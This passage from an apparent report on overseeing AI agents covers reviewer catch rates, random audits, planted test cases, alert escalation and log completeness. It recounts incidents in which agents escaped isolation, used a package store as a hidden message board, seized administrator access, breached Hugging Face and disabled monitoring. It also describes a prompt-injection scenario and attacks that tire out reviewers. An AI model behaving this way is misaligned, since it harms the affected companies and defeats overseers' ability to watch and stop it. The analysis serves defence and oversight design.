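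Large AI developers face a much greater shortage of reviewer time. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from Anthropic's published figures that its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people review about 50 of them after other software has filtered and summarised the flags. At that pace, an incident that produced 5,000 flags for human review would take almost two years to clear, although Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up in an emergency. Because people see only about one flag in 2,000, the filtering software decides almost entirely which flags get human review, and its miss rate deserves as much testing as the monitors'.

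### Random checks of unflagged runs

Reviews of flagged runs can't show what the monitor has missed, so the firm also has to review a random sample of unflagged runs.

Suppose reviewers check 300 unflagged runs and find no harm. If a share *q* of unflagged runs is harmful and reviewers never miss harm, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)^300. That chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the harmful share is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives roughly the same bound. If reviewers catch only 80% of harmful runs, the 300 checks are equivalent to about 240 perfect ones, and the bound rises to about 1.25%.

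A bound of 1.25% would still allow up to 122 harmful runs a week among the firm's 9,782 unflagged runs, while the true number in the example is two. A clean sample of 300 can therefore rule out a badly broken monitor, but it can't confirm that the monitor catches 90% of harmful runs. Reviewers would need 3,750 clean checks, or about 940 hours, to lower the bound to 0.1%.

The firm can spread 300 checks over 12 weeks, doing 25 a week with about six hours of reviewer time. The bound then applies only if the agents, their tasks and the monitor stay much the same over those weeks. The firm can also concentrate on the runs that could do the most damage. If 400 unflagged runs a week have access to payments, and 300 checks drawn from that group find no harmful runs, the group probably contains no more than about five harmful runs a week.

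A single harmful run in the sample raises the bound only moderately, to about 1.6% if reviewers are perfect. But it may be the most valuable result of the checks, because it gives the firm a case that no trigger caught, and staff can search past runs for others like it.

Reviewers may be worse at finding harm in unflagged runs than in flagged ones. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, auto mode allowed 116 of the planted dangerous commands. The testers refused six of these, or 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. If *r* were 5% for unflagged runs, 300 clean checks would give a bound of about 20%. A trained reviewer with 15 minutes should do much better than a tester clicking through prompts, but the firm should measure *r* separately for flagged and unflagged runs.

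*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record the defects they find in random subsets of AI-generated work, such as code changes, along with the severity of each defect, the kind of human review each item received and how long each defect went unnoticed. The paper rates the feasibility of such tracking as low to moderate, partly because people and AI systems often produce the work together. Customer complaints about runs that no trigger flagged would add evidence of defects without using reviewer time.

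### How often reviewers catch harm

The 80% used so far is an assumption. Studies of people who check AI output have found lower figures, some much lower, depending on what the reviewers see and how much they have already reviewed. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a reviewer can appear ineffective because the interface hid the evidence.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hostile instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look acceptable, and only the file's history shows the problem.

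Eighty volunteers were each asked to approve or refuse 12 actions, half of them unsafe. A quarter saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. A second group saw the exact details of the tool call, and a third saw those details with the user's original instruction and a chronological log of events. The fourth group saw the same facts as the log, arranged to show the combined effect of the action and the events that led to it.

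| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the call | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instruction and log in time order | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of arranging that information is less certain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference between the last two groups ran from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The analysis was also exploratory, and the volunteers saw far more unsafe actions than a real reviewer would. Still, the extra time looks worthwhile. The last interface took 17 seconds longer than the first, which costs about 38 cents at $80 an hour. If one request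 in a thousand could cause a $10,000 loss, the higher catch rate would save about $3 per request.

Other tests found lower rates. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, as the previous section described. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients.

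The value of *r* affects both the threshold and the number of harmful runs that reviewers stop. This table applies each rate to the hypothetical firm, with *c* at $20, *L* at $10,000 and time to review every flagged run:

| Source of the rate | *r* | Threshold for *p* | Harmful runs stopped, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption used above | 80% | 0.25% | About 14 |
| Hossain and colleagues, best interface | 75.8% | 0.26% | About 14 |
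| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | 0.44% | About 8 |
| Biro and colleagues, physicians | 25–33% | 0.6–0.8% | About 5 or 6 |
| Anthropic, paid testers | 13.6% | 1.5% | About 2 |

None of these groups did the same work as the firm's reviewers, so the rates show how important it is to measure *r*, but not what its value would be at the firm.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for measuring how well they catch defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed these defects. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

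Automation bias is one possible cause of such misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. A firm that requires reviewers to explain refusals in writing but lets them approve with one click can expect fewer refusals.

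But the evidence for automation bias is mixed. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found it in nine studies and not in four others. All four used experts on tasks suited to their work, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. It counted automation bias only when people followed wrong advice, not when they overlooked a problem because no software pointed it out.

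Approval fatigue has a different cause. People get so many requests that they stop reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But the higher rejection rate for plans suggests that people push back more when they see a whole piece of work and have a real choice to make. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examined software practitioners' permission decisions, also cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

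Some users respond to the volume by turning review off, which makes *r* zero for them. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave users too little information, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do.

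### Planting known errors in the queue

A firm can measure *r* by adding runs it knows are harmful to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues cite precedents for this. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fake images of weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose contents the tester knows but the laboratory does not.

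The firm can plant harmful runs directly in the human queue, which tests only the reviewers, or send them through the monitor first, which tests the whole system, as Pistillo and colleagues propose. If the firm sends 100 harmful runs through the monitor, the monitor flags 90, and the reviewers catch 72 of those, then the overall miss rate is 28%. The monitor missed 10 of the runs and the reviewers missed 18.

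A small test gives only a rough estimate of *r*. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted runs, the estimate is 80%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Across that range, the threshold varies only from about 0.22% to 0.30%, so 50 runs may be enough to set it. The firm would need many more runs to tell whether one reviewer is better than another or whether accuracy falls late in a shift.

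Planted runs have to resemble real ones. The firm could adapt past incidents by changing names, amounts and dates, and should include subtle cases, since obvious ones would make *r* look too high. A reviewer who checks the mail gateway must find matching entries there, or they will realize the run is a test. The firm also needs harmless runs that look suspicious, to measure wrong refusals. A planted action must never run, even if a reviewer approves it. In Anthropic's study, only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command could not run whatever the tester chose.

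Even a careful test is likely to overstate reviewers' real performance. Pistillo and colleagues note that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Planted runs may also make reviewers more alert by raising the share of harmful runs in the queue. Ten planted runs a week would raise that share at the firm from about 8% to 12% and take two and a half hours to review.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which calls these planted items "canaries", suggests that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a change of duties or more training. This is better than using the results mainly to punish reviewers, which would encourage them to refuse anything doubtful. If most reviewers miss the same item, the instructions or the interface are probably at fault.

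Such tests of reviewers still appear to be rare at AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues cite outside tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors, but found no published equivalent for human reviewers. They quote Anthropic's statement that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and report that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

### The case for approving every action

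A firm could avoid choosing thresholds by having a person approve everything an agent does. The argument for this is that any way of selecting what to review can miss harm. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful runs lets the other 10% through unreviewed, and a list of triggers covers only the harms someone anticipated. Prior approval also lets a reviewer stop an action before it has any effect.

Asking people to review fewer actions did not improve their decisions in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In this preregistered study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who reviewed all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of those seven. Others reviewed only the ten actions that a model sent them, including all seven that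 went too far, and blocked 53.9% of the seven. The difference is small, and Yan's main comparisons were with a third group, who set standing rules for kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

That third group blocked the fewest overreaching actions, about 40%. Its members could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests. Standing rules reduce the number of decisions only if people are willing to choose "allow" or "never" in advance.

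The main reply is that a higher volume of requests lowers *r*. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals, and advises firms to reserve human review for decisions where judgment can change the outcome. Yan's sessions averaged about 11 minutes, which is too short to test this. More than a third of the actions in them should have been refused, compared with about one in a thousand at the hypothetical firm. Reviewing the firm's 20,000 weekly requests would take about 90 hours even at 16 seconds each, the time volunteers spent on the shortest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study.

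If the monitor flags 90% of harmful runs and reviewers catch 80% of those, selective review stops 72%. Requiring human approval for every action is safer only if reviewers who see everything still catch more than 72% of harmful actions. Anthropic's testers caught far fewer than that, and they did worse as their sessions went on. They also did poorly at the start, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. A firm therefore can't assume that its reviewers will reach 80% just because it sends them fewer runs.

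*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores how a high volume of actions could make reviewing every action less safe than reviewing only some. Turan labelled 125 actions by a coding agent as safe, needing approval or deserving a block, and deliberately included many hard cases. Software rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and actions above a cut-off went to a simulated reviewer.

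No human reviewers took part. Turan had a language model label the actions in three roles: a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is complete agreement. A separate formula represented fatigue:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)),

where *n* is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th and catches only 20% from the 65th onward.

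| Capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through with full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, reviewing everything lets more danger through than reviewing a selected part. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones to tire the reviewer. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to review, adding 50 routine actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack did not succeed until the attacker had added about 100.

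If reviewers' accuracy declines with volume roughly as the simulation assumes, a firm can make its agents less safe by adding reviews, and the best amount of review depends on the capacity of its staff. The simulation doesn't establish whether real reviewers decline in this way, when the decline begins, or whether 64% is the right share for any firm. Turan describes the result as a consequence of the assumed fatigue and calls for a study with people. The agreement score has a similar limit, since it measures how one model's answers change with its assigned role. Turan also labeled two-thirds of the test actions dangerous, a far higher share than a firm would normally see.

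The threshold formula can include fatigue once a firm has measured it. Suppose each additional review lowers *r* by 0.1 percentage points for the 18 harmful runs in the week's queue. The expected loss is 0.001 × 18 × $10,000 = $180, in addition to the $20 that the review costs in wages. Counting both costs raises the threshold from 0.25% to 2.5%. If *r* stays constant as volume grows, the original threshold applies.

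A firm can test how well reviewers catch errors at different points in a shift and at different daily volumes by planting known errors among their requests. Until it has those results, requiring human approval for every action makes most sense for agents that take few actions with large consequences, such as one that proposes three supplier payments a day. For an agent that runs hundreds of commands an hour, the firm would do better to limit how many requests each reviewer receives and use some of the time saved for random checks.

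## What happens between an alert and a decision

Once a trigger flags a run, the alert has to reach someone with the facts to judge it and the authority to stop the agent before it does more harm. Even a good monitor can't prevent harm if the run continues while the alert waits for review.

### The path from trigger to decision

Suppose an employee of the hypothetical firm asks an agent to merge duplicate customer accounts before invoices go out at 18:00. The agent finds 1,200 pairs and copies the order history from one account in each pair to the other. At 14:05 it proposes to delete the 1,200 old accounts from the live database, and a fixed rule sends the deletion to a person.

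The harness first puts the run on hold. The hold has to cover more than the one tool call, because an agent that is refused may try another way to do the same thing. It should also cover any agents the run started and any jobs it scheduled. The agent can still answer the reviewer's questions. A pattern of behavior across a session can also trigger a hold. IT Brief New Zealand describes a redesigned OpenAI safeguard that pauses a session if the model appears to be bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary, even if no single action breaks a rule.

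Software then looks for related alerts by matching the run, user, credential, destination and time. Suppose a network tool flagged a large transfer from the database machine at 13:50. The transfer looks like a backup on its own, but alongside a proposed bulk deletion it could mean that someone copied the customer data before destroying it. Joining the alerts also gives the reviewer one case to read instead of two.

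But joining alerts into one case can hide a serious one. If someone dismissed the 13:50 alert as routine, the software might add the deletion alert to a closed case that nobody will open again. A new alert should reopen the case. The case should take the severity of its most serious alert and still show the earlier dismissal and the reason for it.

The case then goes to a reviewer who understands the database and has the authority to refuse. AWS recommends automatically filtering out clear policy violations first, so people see only the ambiguous cases. The firm should still count the filtered violations, because repeated refusals are also a trigger.

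The reviewer can approve the action, approve part of it, refuse it and let the agent continue, end the run, or escalate. An approval should apply only to the exact call in the case file, and the harness should check that the data has not changed in the meantime. For example, if a customer places an order through one of the old accounts at 14:20, a deletion approved at 14:30 would destroy that order.

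Finally, the firm records the decision and carries it out. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the reason and the time. Software should then check the result against an independent record. After an approval, the database's own log should show the approved deletions and no others. After a decision to end the run, the record should show no further activity under the agent's credentials.

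### What the case file should hold

The reviewer may have only 15 minutes, so the software should gather the evidence in advance. AWS lists four items for a review request: a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. A reviewer also needs the user's original instruction and a list of missing records. For the merged accounts, the file might look like this:

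| Part of the file | Contents in the example |
|---|---|
| Exact action and arguments | The delete command, all 1,200 account numbers, the database and the credential |
| Instruction | The employee's message in full, with name and time |
| Earlier steps | The agent matched accounts by name and postcode, then copied their order histories |
| What can be undone | Last night's backup would restore the accounts but not today's orders |
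| Missing records | 50 of the 1,200 copy operations have no logged result |
| Related alerts | The 13:50 transfer, with its destination |
| Time limit | Invoices go out at 18:00 |

A reviewer who saw only the agent's own description of the action, "remove empty duplicate accounts", would miss the main problem, which is that 50 of the accounts may hold the only copy of a customer's order history. The reviewer can see this because the software lists the 50 missing results. The reviewer could sensibly approve the other 1,150 deletions, if the matches look right, and have the agent repeat and verify the 50 copies.

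The file should label the agent's reasoning as a claim, and the software should copy the action from the tool call and the earlier steps from the logs. The entry on what can be undone should give any time limit, since a bank may be able to recall a payment for only a few hours.

### Severity, deadlines and the power to stop a run

A severity level sets how fast staff must respond and what software does in the meantime. The hypothetical firm could use the following scheme. A safe point is a moment when no operation is half finished.

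| Severity | Example | While the case waits | Decision due | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | An agent gets past a network restriction | Software stops the run and related runs | 15 minutes | The runs stay stopped, and software pages the next manager |
| High | An agent proposes a bulk deletion | The run is on hold | 1 hour | A second reviewer has an hour, then software refuses the action |
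| Medium | An agent edits files outside its project, with a backup available | The run continues | 4 hours | The run pauses at its next safe point |
| Low | An agent repeats a failed search many times | The run continues | 1 week | The case joins the random checks |

The deadlines should reflect how quickly harm can grow. According to OpenAI, agents went from running code on one machine at Hugging Face to having administrative access across several clusters (groups of linked machines) in under 13 hours. If the first step had triggered an alert at 18:00, a reviewer who opened it at 09:00 the next morning would have been more than two hours too late.

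Each alert should have a deadline for the decision itself. If the clock stops when someone acknowledges the alert, the agent can keep running for hours while everyone assumes a colleague is handling it. AWS advises firms to set a timeout after which the case passes to a second reviewer or software applies a safe default. That default should never be approval, because then any request made at night could go through unread.

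More people should have the power to stop a run than to restart it. An on-call engineer who has to wake a manager for permission loses time when it matters most, and an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a missed one. Restarting exposes the firm to the same problem again, so the person who approves it should have the full case, including what other teams know, and a written answer to each open question. If the team that needs the run to finish makes this decision alone, it has an incentive to accept the first harmless explanation.

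### Stopping or continuing by default

While a case waits, the firm risks one of two losses. Let *p* again be the probability that the run is harmful. Let *W* be the loss the agent could cause before someone decides, and *H* the cost of halting the run. Halting is the better default if

*p* × *W* > *H*, which is the same as *p* > *H* / *W*.

If *W* is $10,000 and a halt costs $200 in delay, the firm should halt any run with a *p* above 2%. In the earlier example, 8.3% of flagged runs were harmful, so the firm should halt the average flagged run. If a halt costs $2,000 because it leaves work half finished, the threshold rises to 20% and the firm should let the average flagged run continue.

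Faster decisions also make it safer to let an agent continue during review. An agent that could do $10,000 of damage overnight might do only $500 in the ten minutes a reviewer takes, which raises the probability of damage needed to justify a halt costing $200 to 40%. Faster review helps only when damage builds up gradually. A single payment or deletion can cause the whole loss at once, so the firm should hold such actions for review however quickly its reviewers respond.

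The harm from a halt can be hard to foresee. At 14:05, both accounts in most pairs hold the same orders. If nobody answers and the software only blocks the deletion, the invoicing system will bill more than a thousand customers twice at 18:00. The safe default for this task is therefore to block the deletion and hold those customers' invoices.

Resuming after a pause can also do damage. OpenAI describes an outage in which a protective mechanism paused some scheduling of its computing capacity while other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many of the servers that run OpenAI's models out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes. No AI agent was involved, but an agent that plans further steps during a hold could cause the same problem. The harness should discard actions queued before or during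 a hold and have the agent read the current state before it proposes new ones.

Firms can make halts less disruptive by dividing long tasks into stages that each end at a safe point, and by writing the steps for undoing each stage before the agent begins it. If reviewers suspect the agent, the harness or a person should carry out those steps, because letting the agent do it would give it more time to do harm or alter the evidence.

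### OpenAI's alerts before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI staff saw part of the problem three times before the company's agents breached Hugging Face in July 2026. The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts the May and June warnings but draws on the same report, so it does not independently confirm them.

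In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the software package store as a message board, as well as cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. The team therefore knew that agents could get around their isolation from one another and from the internet. Neither account names the team or anyone it told. OpenAI was still developing escalation triggers for this kind of behaviour in August, so the team may have had no rule requiring it to alert anyone.

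On 27 June, an alert about a port sweep reached OpenAI's incident responders. They traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that the evaluation's agents were using the package store to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but the staff may have considered suspicious traffic normal because the evaluation tested hacking skills. Tracing an alert to a known evaluation identifies its source but does not establish that anyone authorised the activity.

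The responders also appear not to have known that agents had gained administrator access to the store the previous evening. Neither account indicates that anyone at OpenAI knew this until 5 July. The accounts also do not establish whether the responders had heard about the internet access in May. The evaluation continued, and the agents kept their administrator access for another eight days.

After the store's outage late on 4 July and an alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs that agents had taken control of the store. This time OpenAI quickly took the store offline, preserved its storage for investigators, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used. It told the software's developer about the flaw on 6 July.

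According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Yet the internal team had seen the board in May, and the responders had found it on 27 June. The leaders had good evidence of a security flaw in one service, but not of agents repeatedly looking for ways out of their isolation. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect.

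OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had created a new message board by that afternoon. They breached Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. In its accounts, OpenAI does not mention any alert to staff during those days, and it was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning on these evaluations. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data.

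The alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' role came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a security tool flagged unusual use of accounts connected to the package store. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from a service that stores passwords and keys, and gained administrator control of a research cluster. Staff connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, after comparing evidence with the company.

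Carrying out the decision to stop took days. OpenAI blocked new launches of the evaluation by 20 July, and staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. They then found another version from that family and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

OpenAI's two accounts differ on how much its staff should have done earlier. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but used "should have" in a post published the same day. The stronger wording seems right for the internet access in May, because any access broke a rule of the training environment and staff did not need hindsight to recognise it.

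Stopping the evaluation on 27 June might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI halted the evaluations in early July and repaired the store, but agents found a new route within a day of the restart. The model mainly responsible had also trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. A stop on 27 June would have helped most if OpenAI had used it to connect the alert with the May observations and kept the evaluations paused until it understood both. The decision to resume on 7 July may therefore have mattered more than the advice on 27 June.

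### OpenAI's revised response rules

OpenAI first described its new rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. The two accounts of 26 August added detail. The technical report lists the rules under the heading "Changes made", although several were still plans.

| Part of the response | In force by 26 August 2026 | Planned at that date |
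|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Required for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and for all tool use by the newer Astra models | Cover all work in which a model has tools |
| Notification | A goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after monitoring detects concerning activity | None given |
| Severe alerts | A page to staff at any hour, day or night | Triggers that set the required response for each level of severity |
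| Pausing | Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively call the alert false within 30 minutes of the page | Automatic termination if nobody answers, and eventually automatic shutdown for all severe cases |
| Authority | Paged staff may end the experiment | Clearer rules on who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart |
| Means of stopping | Staff stop the work themselves | A company-wide tool that finds and halts evaluations by type |

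The most important change is the new rule that a severe alert leads to a pause unless staff can show that it is false. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody judged that it had to stop. If notification and assessment each take the full 30 minutes, the pause comes an hour after the monitor detects the activity.

If staff had received a page at 12:03 on 19 July and paused the agents within half an hour, they would have acted more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. But the staff who handled that alert had to start by working out which runs it concerned. A deadline for pausing is hard to meet if staff can't quickly identify what to pause, so the planned tool for finding and halting evaluations may matter as much as the deadline.

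The 30-minute limits might also not apply to alerts like those on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, at least until OpenAI includes security signals in its severity triggers, as it plans to. OpenAI describes the limits in connection with its monitors of agents' reasoning and actions, and those alerts came from other monitoring tools.

OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Like its claim about its production guardrails, this one was made in hindsight. A page would have helped only if someone had then stopped the agents, which did not happen after the 27 June alert.

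OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. The company also reports "great cost and delays" from its wider safety work in August, which included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts) for the latest models it intended to release. Pausing a single experiment for an hour would cost far less, which is a reason to accept some false alarms.

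### How the rules worked in September and October

The first published test of the rules came on 20 September. During training, an agent that was not supposed to have live internet access got around the restriction and sent questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the activity within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), which was well within the 30-minute goal.

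The response was much slower. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, the run did not stop automatically as expected, and this caused confusion about whether it should have. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, five times as long as the August rule allows for a severe alert. The press accounts don't give the alert's severity level, so the rule may not have applied, but access to the live internet looks like the kind of boundary violation that OpenAI had cited as severe.

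In August, OpenAI said it was still building automatic shutdown. By 20 September, staff evidently expected at least this run to stop automatically. A partly introduced safeguard can be worse than none if people assume nothing is wrong when it doesn't trigger. Instructions for reviewers should therefore state that the 30-minute limit applies whether or not the software has stopped the run, and the alert should show whether the run is still active.

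OpenAI then went further than its rule required by pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models and deciding not to resume training the model involved. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had tested its defences and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. This restart had a better basis than the one on 7 July, because OpenAI first had teams of agents try to escape the restricted environments and then fixed the weaknesses they found.

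According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

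Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal coding agents interfered with monitoring on 3 and 6 October. OpenAI detected each case the day it happened, but neither reached P0, its highest severity level, so the system did not stop the work automatically.

The immediate damage may have been small, but interference with monitoring can also hide whatever the agent does next, so immediate damage alone is a poor measure of its severity. The hypothetical firm would do better to treat any such interference as critical until someone has checked what the monitor missed. OpenAI has since moved in this direction. Mynavi News reports that the company's auto-review system can now stop work when it detects an attempt to disable monitoring, and that the company is still developing software to end any task that lacks the required monitoring.

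## How a missing or altered record is detected

Before software can end a task that lacks the required monitoring, it must be able to determine which records the task should have produced. The log alone doesn't show that an entry is missing, so every check for missing entries compares the log with something else, such as a rule ("every tool call has a result") or a second record of the same events.

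### What a run should leave behind

Draft standards offer a starting list. The IETF (2026), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published a draft in July on how agents prove their identity and obtain permission to act. It requires audit events to record at least seven things:

- the agent's verified identity
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the tool or resource
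- the action requested and whether the agent had authorization
- the time, and an identifier that links related records
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of permission or other remedy, and its cause

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues wrote the draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026). An IETF working group has since adopted it, and a version called AIMS (AI Identity Management System) replaced it in September. AIMS is still a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

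As Zhao points out, the seven fields omit the arguments that determine an action's effect. A log that met only this minimum would show that an agent had permission to use the mail tool at 10:02:14, but not who received the email or what was attached. The fields also omit the action's result. A firm should add both, because without them it can barely match an entry with any other record.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for software logs, covers different information. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which is still in development, defines separate entries for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. OpenTelemetry's fields include a tool call's arguments and identifier. Its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends recording token counts but makes the messages sent to the model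 optional, so a harness can follow the conventions and keep the counts without the text. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* adds that the fields identify which software ran but not who authorised it. A firm that wants to check both authorisation and effects therefore needs fields from both drafts.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that records the action the model proposed separately from the command that ran. It also records policy checks, human approval, effects, the sources the agent read, the versions of its code and any delegation between agents. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some providers may prohibit customers from logging it. Separate fields make a log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one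 of them relevant, while a search on the structured field returned just that one.

For the document agent in Zhao's case, the list of expected records might look like this:

| Event | Fields that a check needs | Where a second record could exist |
|---|---|---|
| Run starts | Run number, agent version, user, instruction | The system that starts runs |
| Model call | Request number, text, token counts | The model provider |
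| Approval | Approver, recipient, attachment hash, time | The authorization server |
| Tool call | Call number, tool, full arguments, time | The mail gateway or operating system |
| Tool result | Number of the call, outcome | The outside service |
| Run ends | Reason for stopping, total number of entries | The system that starts runs |

Nobody can know in advance how many emails a run will send, so the list has to contain rules as well as fixed items. For example, one rule is that every external email must have records of an earlier approval, a tool call, a result and delivery at the gateway. The firm should also update the list whenever it updates the harness. If a new version renames an event, checks against the old list will show a gap in every run.

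### Checks for missing entries, from weakest to strongest

The simplest check uses sequence numbers. If the harness numbers its entries and the stored log goes from 41 to 43, entry 42 was lost, perhaps on its way to storage. The check can't detect an entry that the harness never created, because the next entry gets the number it would have had.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, leaves some of the model's tool calls out of its record. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per message. If the model requests more, SWE-agent rejects the whole message and tells the model to try again with just one, but records neither the message nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Everything in those records was true, and numbering the entries would not have revealed the omissions.

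Start and end markers can reveal that a log lost its last entries, especially if the end marker includes the total number of entries. But a log may also lack an end marker because the run is still in progress. A run that produced no log has no markers to compare, so the system that starts runs should keep its own list of run numbers.

Regular "still alive" signals from the logger help to tell a quiet agent from a failed logger. An agent that waits 20 minutes for a tool may write nothing. If the logger sends a signal every 30 seconds and the last one arrived at 14:10:00, logging probably failed within the next half minute. The signals should take the same path as the log entries and include the latest entry number. Otherwise they could keep arriving while a full disk rejects every entry. Even then, the signals show only that the logger was working, and a working logger can omit actions.

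A stronger method is to write an entry before each action and close it afterwards. If the harness waits for storage to confirm the entry before acting, a logging failure also blocks the action. If the harness crashes halfway through, the open entry identifies the action whose outcome is unknown.

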